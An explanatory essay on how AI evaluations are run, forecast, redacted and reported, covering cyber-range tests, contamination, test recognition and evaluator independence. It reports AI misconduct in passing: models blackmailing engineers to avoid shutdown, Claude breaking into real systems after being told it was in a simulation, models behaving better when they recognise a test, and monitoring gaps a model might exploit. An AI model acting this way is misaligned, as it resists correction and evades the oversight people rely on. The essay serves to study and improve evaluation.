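The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, with its cyber safeguards switched off. No security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the model more initial access than the institute had intended, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes as a head start. For these reasons, the result doesn't show that a customer could use the public product to break into a real company.

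Twelve successes in a row are still strong evidence of ability. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of achieving this, so the true rate under these conditions is probably higher. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. Measuring how much the extra access helped would require a rerun without the setup error.

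Two models now succeed every time, so they can no longer be ranked by success rate, but they can still be ranked by time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 61% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. A future series on Zero Energy could track cost, which also matters to an attacker with a limited budget.

### What a reader could have predicted

By April 2026, a reader had good reason to expect that models would soon complete The Last Ones regularly. The average number of steps completed had risen from 16 to 22 between two models released about two months apart, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit. The institute warned that networks without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

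Some readers might have tried a more exact forecast. The website tokenfeed reports that in February the institute shortened its estimate of how long AI cyber ability takes to double, from eight months to 4.7. If that refers to the length of task a model can complete, 20 hours of human work in April would become about 56 hours in mid-November, or about 37 hours at the older rate.

Neither number shows whether a model could break into a well-protected network. The Last Ones contained a route for the attacker to find, and finding it depended partly on persistence. Until a model got into Zero Energy, nobody could be sure that a way in existed. The institute said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, which was the right conclusion from its evidence.

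Later results were more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September report by the outside evaluator Irregular, found that the model succeeded every time in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. On Zero Energy, Sol later failed every time, while Astra succeeded in every completed run. A reader of Irregular's report could easily have concluded that Astra was only slightly better than Sol and that a hardened network was safe from both. Irregular's simulation had become too easy to show how large the gap was, and its "fully hardened" targets may have been harder than the institute's network.

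The earlier results therefore supported preparing for attacks on better-protected networks, but they could not show when to expect them. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote after the test that the people who built Zero Energy had expected the range to hold for much longer.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks tend to last only one to three years before the best models approach full marks, according to Epoch AI. To follow progress for longer, the group combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. When an old benchmark becomes too easy, newer ones can extend the index because some models have been tested on both. An index score has no meaning by itself, but Epoch AI publishes curves that show how well a model with a given score should do on each benchmark.

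On September 1, 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the index scores of 13 models that had each set a record since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. The line rises by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI extended it to the end of 2026 and added a 90% prediction interval, so anyone could check the forecast against later models.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The forecast for early September was about 165, with an interval from 162 to 171, so the result was good but unsurprising. Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174. The forecast for that date was about 168, with an interval from 164 to 174, which put Fable 5.2 about five months ahead of the forecast.

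Fable 5.2's score is too close to the interval's upper limit of 173.9 to say whether it fell inside. Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index before it published the score, and the change moved the scores of stronger models by about 1 point on average, which is more than the distance between this score and the limit. The interval was also meant for the next model to set a record, and GPT-6 Astra had already done that.

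A score as high as Fable 5.2's should occur about one time in 20 even if the trend has not changed, so Bogaart and colleagues at Epoch AI called it "just one data point" when they discussed whether AI was speeding up AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, which makes a fluke less likely, but two models from the same month can't establish a new trend.

A trend can also break. Before reasoning models, the record had been rising by about 6 points a year. Extending that slower trend to November 2026 would have given a score of about 146, 28 points too low. The prediction interval allows for the usual scatter around the trend, but not for a new way of building models.

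The index is a weak guide to any particular danger. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 and GPT-6 Astra scored 169, a gap equal to about seven months of ordinary progress, yet Sol failed completely on Zero Energy while Astra succeeded completely. High scores can also overstate how useful a model is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

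### Scoring developers' predictions

A developer knows more than outsiders about its next model, so its forecasts could be the most useful. Clear examples are scarce. The closest is from August 2026, when OpenAI said that Astra, then unreleased, had done well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

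Events supported the warning. OpenAI later judged that both Astra models met the Critical threshold, and the institute said its Zero Energy results supported that judgment. The warning was also early, since the institute published those results about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's launch. But OpenAI was describing a model it had already begun to test, which is much easier than predicting one it had not yet trained.

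The statement also can't be scored properly, because it contains no probability. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. When the event happens, a forecast of 90% scores 0.01, one of 50% scores 0.25 and one of 10% scores 0.81. "Cannot rule out" is consistent with all three forecasts, and it would not have been wrong if Astra had turned out to be harmless.

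Larkfield, the fictional maker of Heron 2, could add one sentence to its report predicting, with 80% confidence, that its best model in June 2027 will complete between 78% and 88% of the FormFill tasks under the same protocol. The result of one forecast would prove little, but after ten such forecasts, readers could check whether about eight had come true and use that to judge how far to trust the next one.

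### When a reassuring result is wrong

Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because a model that fails to break into a network might have succeeded with a larger budget, better tools or a different prompt. The institute acknowledged in *Early lessons* that it was far from being able to claim that its methods showed the most a determined user could achieve. In a threshold test, testers should therefore report how hard they tried and treat a failure as evidence only about that level of effort.

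Even skilled testers can't find a rare failure if it doesn't happen during the test. When Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests, it found three cases in which Claude had got into real systems. If each case took up one transcript, a random sample of 1,000 would have had a 2% chance of including any of them. Testers would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses. In a product with a million uses a day, that behaviour would occur about ten times daily.

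This limits what a series can show about safety. If three successive models each have no failures in 300 runs, the chart will be flat at zero even if the true rate has risen from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. Records of real use give better warning of rare behaviour than tests before release do, although the warning comes after the first harm.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. When Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score badly, the model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 52% of the samples. The set-up itself probably made the test recognisable. The true figure could be higher, since a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

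A model's ability to recognise tests could create a false trend even if nothing else changed. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 10% of all other cases. If it recognises 52% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be 4.8%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of them, the measured rate will fall to 1%. Readers would see this as a large improvement in safety, even though the rate in real use would still be 10%.

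A report can guard against this by giving the recognition rate beside every result on conduct, and the misbehaviour rate separately for samples with and without signs of recognition. The split is imperfect because the tests a model fails to recognise may differ in other ways, such as being shorter. Testers can also build their scenarios from records of real use, which should make the tests harder to recognise.

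Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters less when the test measures ability and the model succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have broken into Zero Energy without the necessary skill, whether or not it knew the network was a simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence about its ability, because a model can fail on purpose, although there is no sign that Sol did.

A model that believes it is being tested doesn't always behave better, either. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, testers had told Claude it was in a simulation, and it went on to break into real systems. A model that mistakes a real network for an exercise may do things it would otherwise refuse to do. On the institute's ranges in April, there was also no penalty for setting off security alerts, so the models' behaviour there is a poor guide to how cautious they would be on a network they believed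 was real.

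## Deciding what to withhold

A full record of how GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy would let other testers check the result, but it might also teach someone to break into a real company. Testers and developers may withhold details because a test question is dangerous in itself, an attack is easy to copy, publication could spoil a test for later models, a competitor could learn a trade secret, or the tester promised somebody confidentiality. All of these can be good reasons, but testers and developers can also use them to hide a weak test or an embarrassing result.

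### Dangerous test items

Testers may need questions and correct answers about making a biological weapon to find out whether a model could help someone make one. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada advises sharing such sets only with vetted people who need them, rather than releasing them publicly. Testers can instead publish how they wrote and checked the questions, general facts about the set, and perhaps some invented examples.

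Hardly anyone wants the dangerous answers published, but withholding a whole test set because part of it is dangerous is easier to object to. A biology test may include questions that any student handbook answers, and publishing those would let readers judge how well the questions are written. But sorting the questions takes expert time, and a long list of harmless ones could still point a weapon maker to the topics that matter.

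If all the test questions stay secret, readers can't check them, as with Gray Swan's private test items. A report on a secret test should therefore name a second organisation that has clearance and has examined the questions.

### Attack methods and the comparison with software

Supporters of publishing attack methods often borrow their argument from computer security, where researchers publish flaws so that people will fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether the argument applies to AI. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile.

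Whether publication helps attackers depends on what they could find out anyway and on whether they can use what they read. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Defenders benefit if they did not already know about the problem, if publication brings more people to work on it, if a good fix exists, and if the fix is easy to spread.

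Software flaws often meet these conditions. A programmer can usually write a complete fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. An attacker could use it to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

Some invented numbers show how much the fix matters. Suppose 1,000 people would like to exploit a flaw. Fifty could find the method themselves, another 350 could use it if someone published it, and the other 600 could not use it even then. A rough measure of the danger is the number of people able to attack, multiplied by the share of users still exposed:

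| | Nothing published | Warning and fix published | Method published as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix reaches 95% of users | 50 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Fix reaches 20% of users | 50 | 40 | 320 |

Publishing the method is safer than publishing nothing when the fix reaches nearly everyone, as security researchers argue, but publishing only the warning and the fix is safer still. If the fix reaches few users, publishing the method is more than six times as dangerous as publishing nothing.

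A jailbreak of a model that runs on the developer's own servers falls between the two rows. The developer can change the model for every customer at once, so a fix is easy to deploy, but it may only make the attack succeed less often. A jailbreak of a downloaded model is closer to the second row. Nobody can recall the copies, and most of them will never be safe, so the usual delay of about 90 days before publication achieves much less.

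Keeping an attack secret may do little to protect a model that people can download, because anyone with a copy can search for attacks without limit. If 300 of the 400 capable attackers could find the attack unaided, publishing it would raise the danger only from 300 to 320. Contestants in Gray Swan's first contest often jailbroke open models within minutes, so attacks like theirs are hardly worth hiding. The case for permanent secrecy is much stronger for a rare method that gets a model to help with a biological weapon.

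The table also relies on the uncertain assumptions that a warning alone gets people to act and that the fix does not reveal the method. Companies sometimes act only under public pressure, and Epoch AI's researchers used a freely downloadable model to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. This kind of AI help also enables some of the 600 people who could not use a method to use it.

Other harms have no technical fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The fraud exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which a software update can't fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their framework leaves out the other benefits of openness, such as holding a company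 to account, so a tester would have to weigh those separately.

They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the method anyway. If every researcher reasoned this way, the method would certainly come out. They suggest that researchers ask what they would want the whole field to decide.

### How contamination happens

Contamination can happen without bad intent. A test's makers put the questions and answers on a website, and people copy them into forums and code collections. A developer's software later gathers those pages along with billions of others and adds them to the training data. During training, the model learns to predict the text of the answers. When a tester later asks the same questions, the model can recall an answer without being able to work it out.

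Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a test without having seen them, and has memorised the answers to a random 30% of the test. It gets all the memorised questions right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 72%. A better model that can solve 70% of the questions and has seen none of them will score 70% and appear slightly worse.

The problem affects serious tests such as HCAST, METR's collection of tasks for AI agents. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 64 of the tasks, about 34%, have public solutions, as METR acknowledges, and argues that the solutions are almost certainly in the training data of leading models. It is unclear how many of the 64 are among the 97 tasks in the benchmark that the article criticises. A public solution doesn't prove that a model memorised it, but outsiders cannot check without seeing the training data.

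A developer can also make a test unreliable without using any of its questions, by training on similar ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models that had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on cases like those in the test improved the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits of their behaviour, so anyone who saw only the test scores would have thought the models were safer in general.

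According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, 3 million tokens of conversations in which an AI advises people on ethical dilemmas raised test scores as much as 85 million tokens that imitated the test's scenarios. The finding comes from one company's models and one kind of misbehaviour, but it is a good reason to keep at least one test that the developer has never seen or copied.

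### Remedies for contamination

The most direct remedy is to withhold some questions and compare scores on the public and secret sets. Suppose the makers of a test divide 1,000 questions at random, publish 500 and keep 500 secret. If a model scores 82% on the public half and 70% on the secret half, the 12-point gap is well outside the margin of error of about 5 points, so contamination is the likely cause. With only 50 secret questions, the margin would be about 13 points and the gap could be due to chance. The Canadian department considers how much to withhold an open question, but argues that only withholding a large share will help much, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones.

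Keeping questions secret means that only their holder can rerun that part of the test. Even the holder cannot keep them secret forever, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the developer's servers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, give this as the reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" part of the ARC-AGI puzzles and not the fully secret part. They explore cryptographic and hardware methods that might protect both the tester's questions and the developer's model.

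A canary string is a long random code that a test's makers put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. Adding the string barely affects reproducibility, because everyone else can still read and rerun the test. If a model can reproduce the code, it was probably trained on at least one of the files. But the method fails when someone copies a question without the code, and it depends on developers choosing to filter.

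Some testers publish a single example question and withhold the rest. Readers can then see the format and roughly how hard the questions are, but they can't rerun the test, and they have to trust that the example is typical. Choosing it at random would help, since a tester will be tempted to show the best question. The published question should no longer count towards the score.

Makers can also replace the questions regularly. New questions give a clean measurement for a while, and publishing the old ones eventually lets outsiders check past results. However, scores from different editions are not directly comparable unless some models are tested on both, and writing good questions is expensive. For a test that people will use for years, it is sensible to keep most of the current questions secret, put a canary string in everything, and publish each edition when the next one replaces it.

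### Trade secrets and promises of confidentiality

Developers have real secrets to protect. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements, including better model designs, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that learned such an improvement from a test report would save a lot of money. Details of safeguards can also be sensitive, because rivals may copy them and attackers may use them.

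The same paper lists less respectable motives. A developer may keep its training data secret to make copyright claims harder, or be vague about versions so that it can send evaluators one model and sell customers another. An outsider who sees only the words "commercially sensitive" can't tell which motive applies.

A developer can sometimes give readers what they need without revealing trade secrets. For example, a report must identify the exact model, but it can do so with an arbitrary code for each version, which reveals nothing about the model's design. Most details of an evaluation protocol, such as the prompt, the number of attempts and the grading rules for a public benchmark, rarely give a competitor much help in training a model. A developer that withholds them as trade secrets should therefore have to explain why.

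People's confidentiality is usually easier to respect. Red-teamers may want to stay anonymous, and customers' conversations may contain medical or financial details. Testers can replace names with roles and give totals instead of transcripts. For example, a report can state, without naming anyone, that six paid testers, two of them doctors, spent 200 hours on a model. But leaving out names makes some claims harder to check, as in Anthropic's October report on how its models behave on real websites.

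### Three versions of one finding

The Canadian department's main proposal is to write for three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, but as little as possible that would help misuse. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes and independent overseers, get more sensitive material under controls. The developer may get everything it needs to repair the model, including the details of the attack.

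Suppose an outside red team tests Heron 2, the fictional form-filling agent, and finds that a prepared document can make it copy one client's details into another client's form. The team could write three versions:

| Reader | Text |
|---|---|
| Larkfield, the developer, at once | "A prepared document made Heron 2 copy one client's details into another client's form in 12 of 200 attempts. The encrypted file contains the documents and transcripts. Text from the previous client seems to stay in the agent's memory. Please retest any fix with new documents as well as these." |
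| A government institute, a week later | "Heron 2 mixed up two clients' details in 12 of 200 attempts. The documents are of type 4 in our shared catalogue. The attack also worked on one other company's agent (case 31), which has no fix yet. We attach coded results for every attempt, and your staff may watch a rerun." |
| The public, after the fix | "A prepared document could make Heron 2 copy one client's details into another client's form. It worked in 12 of 200 attempts (6%). Six testers spent 240 hours on the exercise. After Larkfield changed the agent, new testers failed in all 300 attempts. Customers with older versions should process each client separately. We have withheld the method because another product has the same flaw. A government institute has watched a rerun." |

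The public version keeps the success rate, the effort required and the retest results, because none of these would help an attacker. A customer can decide what to do without knowing how the document works. Researchers can't repeat the attack themselves, though the institute can do it for them.

METR used a similar arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's account in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which of their non-public evidence went into the public report, but they had no editorial control over that report.

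In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It is therefore giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its results. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

Critics doubt that the trusted readers are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre with some of those employees. These ties are a good reason to give more than one body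 access, though they don't show that any METR finding is wrong.

Each trusted reader who receives withheld material is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and that in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive and called both incidents near-misses.

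### When the missing evidence points the other way

Withholding evidence does the most damage when that evidence would have changed a reader's mind. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, with some passages removed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version for their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

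According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic omitted weaknesses in its monitoring from the public version to keep them out of search engines and training data. The concern is plausible, because a future model that had read a list of gaps might learn to use them. But the omission made the company look safer than its own evidence did. Anthropic could have kept the examples secret and said publicly that they made the monitoring look worse.

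Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or remove any part of it, but did neither. Readers therefore learned which conclusion the missing examples supported, though not what the examples were.

The report's section on AI research has a similar problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public sentence was consistent with this estimate but left out most of the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found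 it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its own study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR was free to give its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that most of the team put the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The missing evidence might have allowed an outside expert to narrow that range. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

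Trusted access catches some errors. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February report, noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also judged the report's evidence too weak to support its conclusion, and agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. Cotra's argument for publishing as much as possible applies here, because a reader who had only the report and METR's verdict would not know how much that verdict depended on the other evidence.

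The US government has withheld far more. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records about the framework and then sued for them. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government handed over 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. They showed that two senior officials had taken part in the discussion but gave almost no information about how the tests work. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

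Some of that secrecy may be justified, since tests of hacking or weapons knowledge could contain dangerous material. But the government could publish which risks it tests for, what result would delay a release and who decides, without publishing the test questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has described its cyber ranges in that way, giving the number of runs, the conditions and the costs. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, called the secrecy around the American tests "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". Without the criteria, a developer can't prepare for those tests, and outsiders can't tell whether two companies were treated the same.

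### How to mark a redaction

A black bar or the words "removed for safety" don't show whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR's recent reviews are more informative because each begins with a summary of whether the company removed anything and whether the findings depended on it. The November study also has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Among earlier reviews, METR tried to mark the conclusions that rested on non-public evidence in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and in March it counted five missing passages in the report it was reviewing (METR, 2026).

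A model report could use the same idea for each redaction. Here is an entry for the finding about Heron 2:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind | Attack method |
| Amount | Two paragraphs and 12 documents |
| Reason | Another company's agent has the same flaw and no fix yet |
| Who decided | The red team, at the other company's request |
| Who has seen the full version | Larkfield and a government institute |
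| Effect on the conclusion | Makes the flaw look slightly worse, because the attack needs little skill |
| Next review | March 1, 2027, or when the other company releases a fix |

Most importantly, the entry should state whether the missing material supports the conclusion, weakens it or makes no difference, and whether the conclusion would stand without it. If Anthropic had marked its monitoring examples as "weakens", readers would have learned this from Anthropic rather than from METR.

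The people who made a redaction shouldn't be the only ones to judge its effect. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic had a Claude model check whether the draft omitted or over-redacted information the model knew. This check is easy to do and may catch careless omissions, but Anthropic built the checker, and the report was partly about whether such models can be trusted. An outside body that has read both the redacted and unredacted versions is a better judge.

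Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide, as METR found in November. The report can at least give their number and effect. Each redaction should also have a review date, because withheld information becomes less sensitive over time. An attack method may be harmless once every affected product has a fix, and developers can publish a test question once they retire it.

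## Judging whether a model report says enough

Hardly anyone has time to read every model report in full. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) counted about 476,000 words in the 22 model and system cards they collected. A reader with an hour can still judge a report fairly well by making a few checks in a sensible order, because an early failure can make the later checks pointless. For instance, if the developer tested a different version of the model, there is little reason to study the prompts.

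These are the checks, applied to the sample record for Heron 2, Larkfield's fictional form-filling agent:

| Check | What to look for | Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a report for this version? | The identifier of the model the reader will use | Yes: heron-2-2026-10-14 |
| What claim does the test support? | A purpose, stated before the score | Heron 2 completes more forms than Heron 1 |
| Is the protocol stated? | Prompt, settings, tools, attempts, grading | Yes, almost completely |
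| Is there a baseline? | A score for people or another model on the same test | No score for Heron 1 or for tax preparers |
| Who ran the test? | The tester, who paid, and who could edit the findings | Larkfield's own staff, with no outside review |
| What is missing? | Omissions that could change the answer | Nobody checked the training data for FormFill tasks |
| What would have changed the conclusion? | A result that would have counted against the claim | Not stated |

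Larkfield describes the protocol in great detail but fails the fourth check. It ran the test to compare Heron 2 with Heron 1 but published only Heron 2's score of 71.5%. The omission is easy to overlook among so many completed fields, and the detail about temperature and token limits doesn't make up for it.

### Finding the report for the right version

When Reed and colleagues chose model reports to compare in 2025, they found that some companies had published none for their flagship models, and others had published too little about their chemical and biological tests to make a comparison worthwhile. According to Campsie and colleagues, Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model to come with extensive documentation. Customers can't rely on tests that nobody has described, even though a missing report doesn't prove that the developer skipped testing.

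If a report exists, the reader should compare its model identifier with the product's. The identifiers may differ if the developer has updated the model since launch. The safeguards may also differ, as they do between Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Readers can also compare the report's table of contents with that of the previous model's report. This is a quick way to notice dropped tests, which developers seldom announce. A test may have been dropped because it became too easy or because the new model did worse on it.

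Length is a poor guide to quality, because even a 200-page report may lack the result a particular reader needs. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards contained dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. They also found that some developers concentrated on ability, while others gave more space to safety or to the decision to release.

### The 28 criteria of STREAM

The next step is to state the claim behind each important test in one sentence. The claim "This model is better at biology than the last one" needs only two comparable scores, but "This model could not help a novice make a weapon" needs much more evidence, including a reason to think the test covers the hard parts of making one.

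STREAM, the reporting checklist from McCaslin and colleagues, starts with this link between a test and a danger. They wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, and its 28 criteria fall into six categories:

| Category | Criteria | What the report should contain |
|---|---|---|
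| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test concerns; the scores that would indicate or rule out a dangerous ability; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions; how the makers wrote and checked the grading rules; who or what graded the answers, how, and how well graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version; the active safeguards and any allowance for them; how testers tried to get the model's best performance |
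| Model performance | 3 | A mean or maximum score; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they scored and under what conditions; or the reason for having none, and another comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion and its evidence; what would have refuted it; a forecast; the time allowed for interpretation before release; notable disagreements |

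An ordinary test doesn't have to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. Three apply to human graders and three to grader models. Three apply if there is a human baseline and two if there isn't. A test with one kind of grader and a human baseline therefore has to meet 23.

An assessor marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The rubric lists a minimum for partial credit and further elements for full credit. A developer that leaves out a detail for security reasons can still earn credit by having an outside body examine the detail and vouch for it in the report.

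The criterion on time before release is useful because a developer that receives a worrying result the evening before a launch has little chance to work out what it means. If the report gives the dates of the test and the release, a reader can at least see how long the developer had.

A high mark on STREAM shows only that a report is clear. McCaslin and colleagues designed the checklist to judge reporting, so a developer could satisfy every criterion by clearly describing a badly designed test. The checklist doesn't cover red teaming or experiments that compare people working with and without a model's help. McCaslin and colleagues think much of the checklist would apply to other subjects, such as hacking.

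### Three model reports from 2025

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available. All three predate STREAM, so the assessment shows what developers chose to include without a checklist.

Across the three reports, developers fully met 8 of 23 criteria for at least one test and partly met another 8. None of them met the other 7. These totals are generous because they take the best example of each criterion from any test in any report. No single test came close to 16:

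| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

The developers left out different information, even when they used versions of the same virology test. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Each could have improved its report by adding the type of figure a rival included, and neither type would have helped anyone make a weapon.

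The seven criteria that nobody met included a sample question, a full description of elicitation, and what evidence would have refuted the developer's conclusion. Developers may have left out the first two because a sample question could reveal something dangerous and details of elicitation could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest removing the most sensitive words, such as the name of a pathogen, from the question and showing the full elicitation details to an independent body.

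Anthropic's Opus 4 report included results from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps involved in making them. Without a sample question, readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan, and these abilities have very different implications. The set was also so small that, even if the questions were independent, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

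One limit of the assessment is that all three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with some of their marks. To reduce subjectivity, two of them usually marked each test separately before the whole group settled any differences. They ran short of time for Gemini, so only one person marked it at first. They also sent the results to the companies for comment.

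Three reports are too few to rank the companies, and the field has changed considerably since then. Even in 2025, Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Their findings are now more useful as a list of what to look for in a report than as an assessment of current ones.

### What expert scores added to Gemini's results

Google published a chart comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests. The new model did somewhat better on every test, but the chart didn't show whether it had improved from poor to mediocre or from good to expert, which would call for different responses.

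Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests, and the gap on the other three was plausibly within the margin of error. This comparison gave readers reason to think that the model was about as good as an expert at answering such questions, which they could not tell from its scores alone.

That doesn't show that Gemini could guide somebody through a real attack, which would also take materials and practical skill. But a score well below the experts' would have been reassuring, and the added scores showed that Gemini's wasn't. A customer comparing Gemini models might not care about this, but someone deciding whether Google needed stronger safeguards would.

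A reader should check whether the baseline and the model's score came from the same questions, answer format, time allowed and tools. In the virology test discussed earlier, the expert score came from a harder version than the one Gemini took, so that comparison favors the model.

The word "expert" needs a definition too. Suppose ten virologists average 40% on a test and the best of them gets 70%. A model that scores 55% is better than the average expert and worse than the best one, and a developer could truthfully report whichever comparison it preferred. STREAM therefore includes criteria on how the testers recruited people and what those people scored.

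### Who runs the tests, and who pays

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or roughly two per card.

The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards. Some receive money from developers they help evaluate, and a small group of charities, companies and governments provides much of the funding. The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may have missed other connections.

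For each outside test, a reader can use the Audit Card from Staufer and colleagues as a list of questions about the evaluator. A reader can also check the evaluator's website for findings that the developer's system card leaves out. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers choose which outside findings to feature in their system cards.

An evaluator can depend on a developer without being paid by it. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, is unusually informative about one such case. In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. It received nothing directly from the companies, and it had not carried out any paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

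A table of payments from companies would show zero for Transluce, although well over a third of its income came from people with a personal interest in two of those companies. These donors can't dictate its findings, but they could stop giving. Transluce publishes the figures, so readers can judge how much this matters. They can't do that with an evaluator that discloses only its contracts.

### The dispute over independent evaluators

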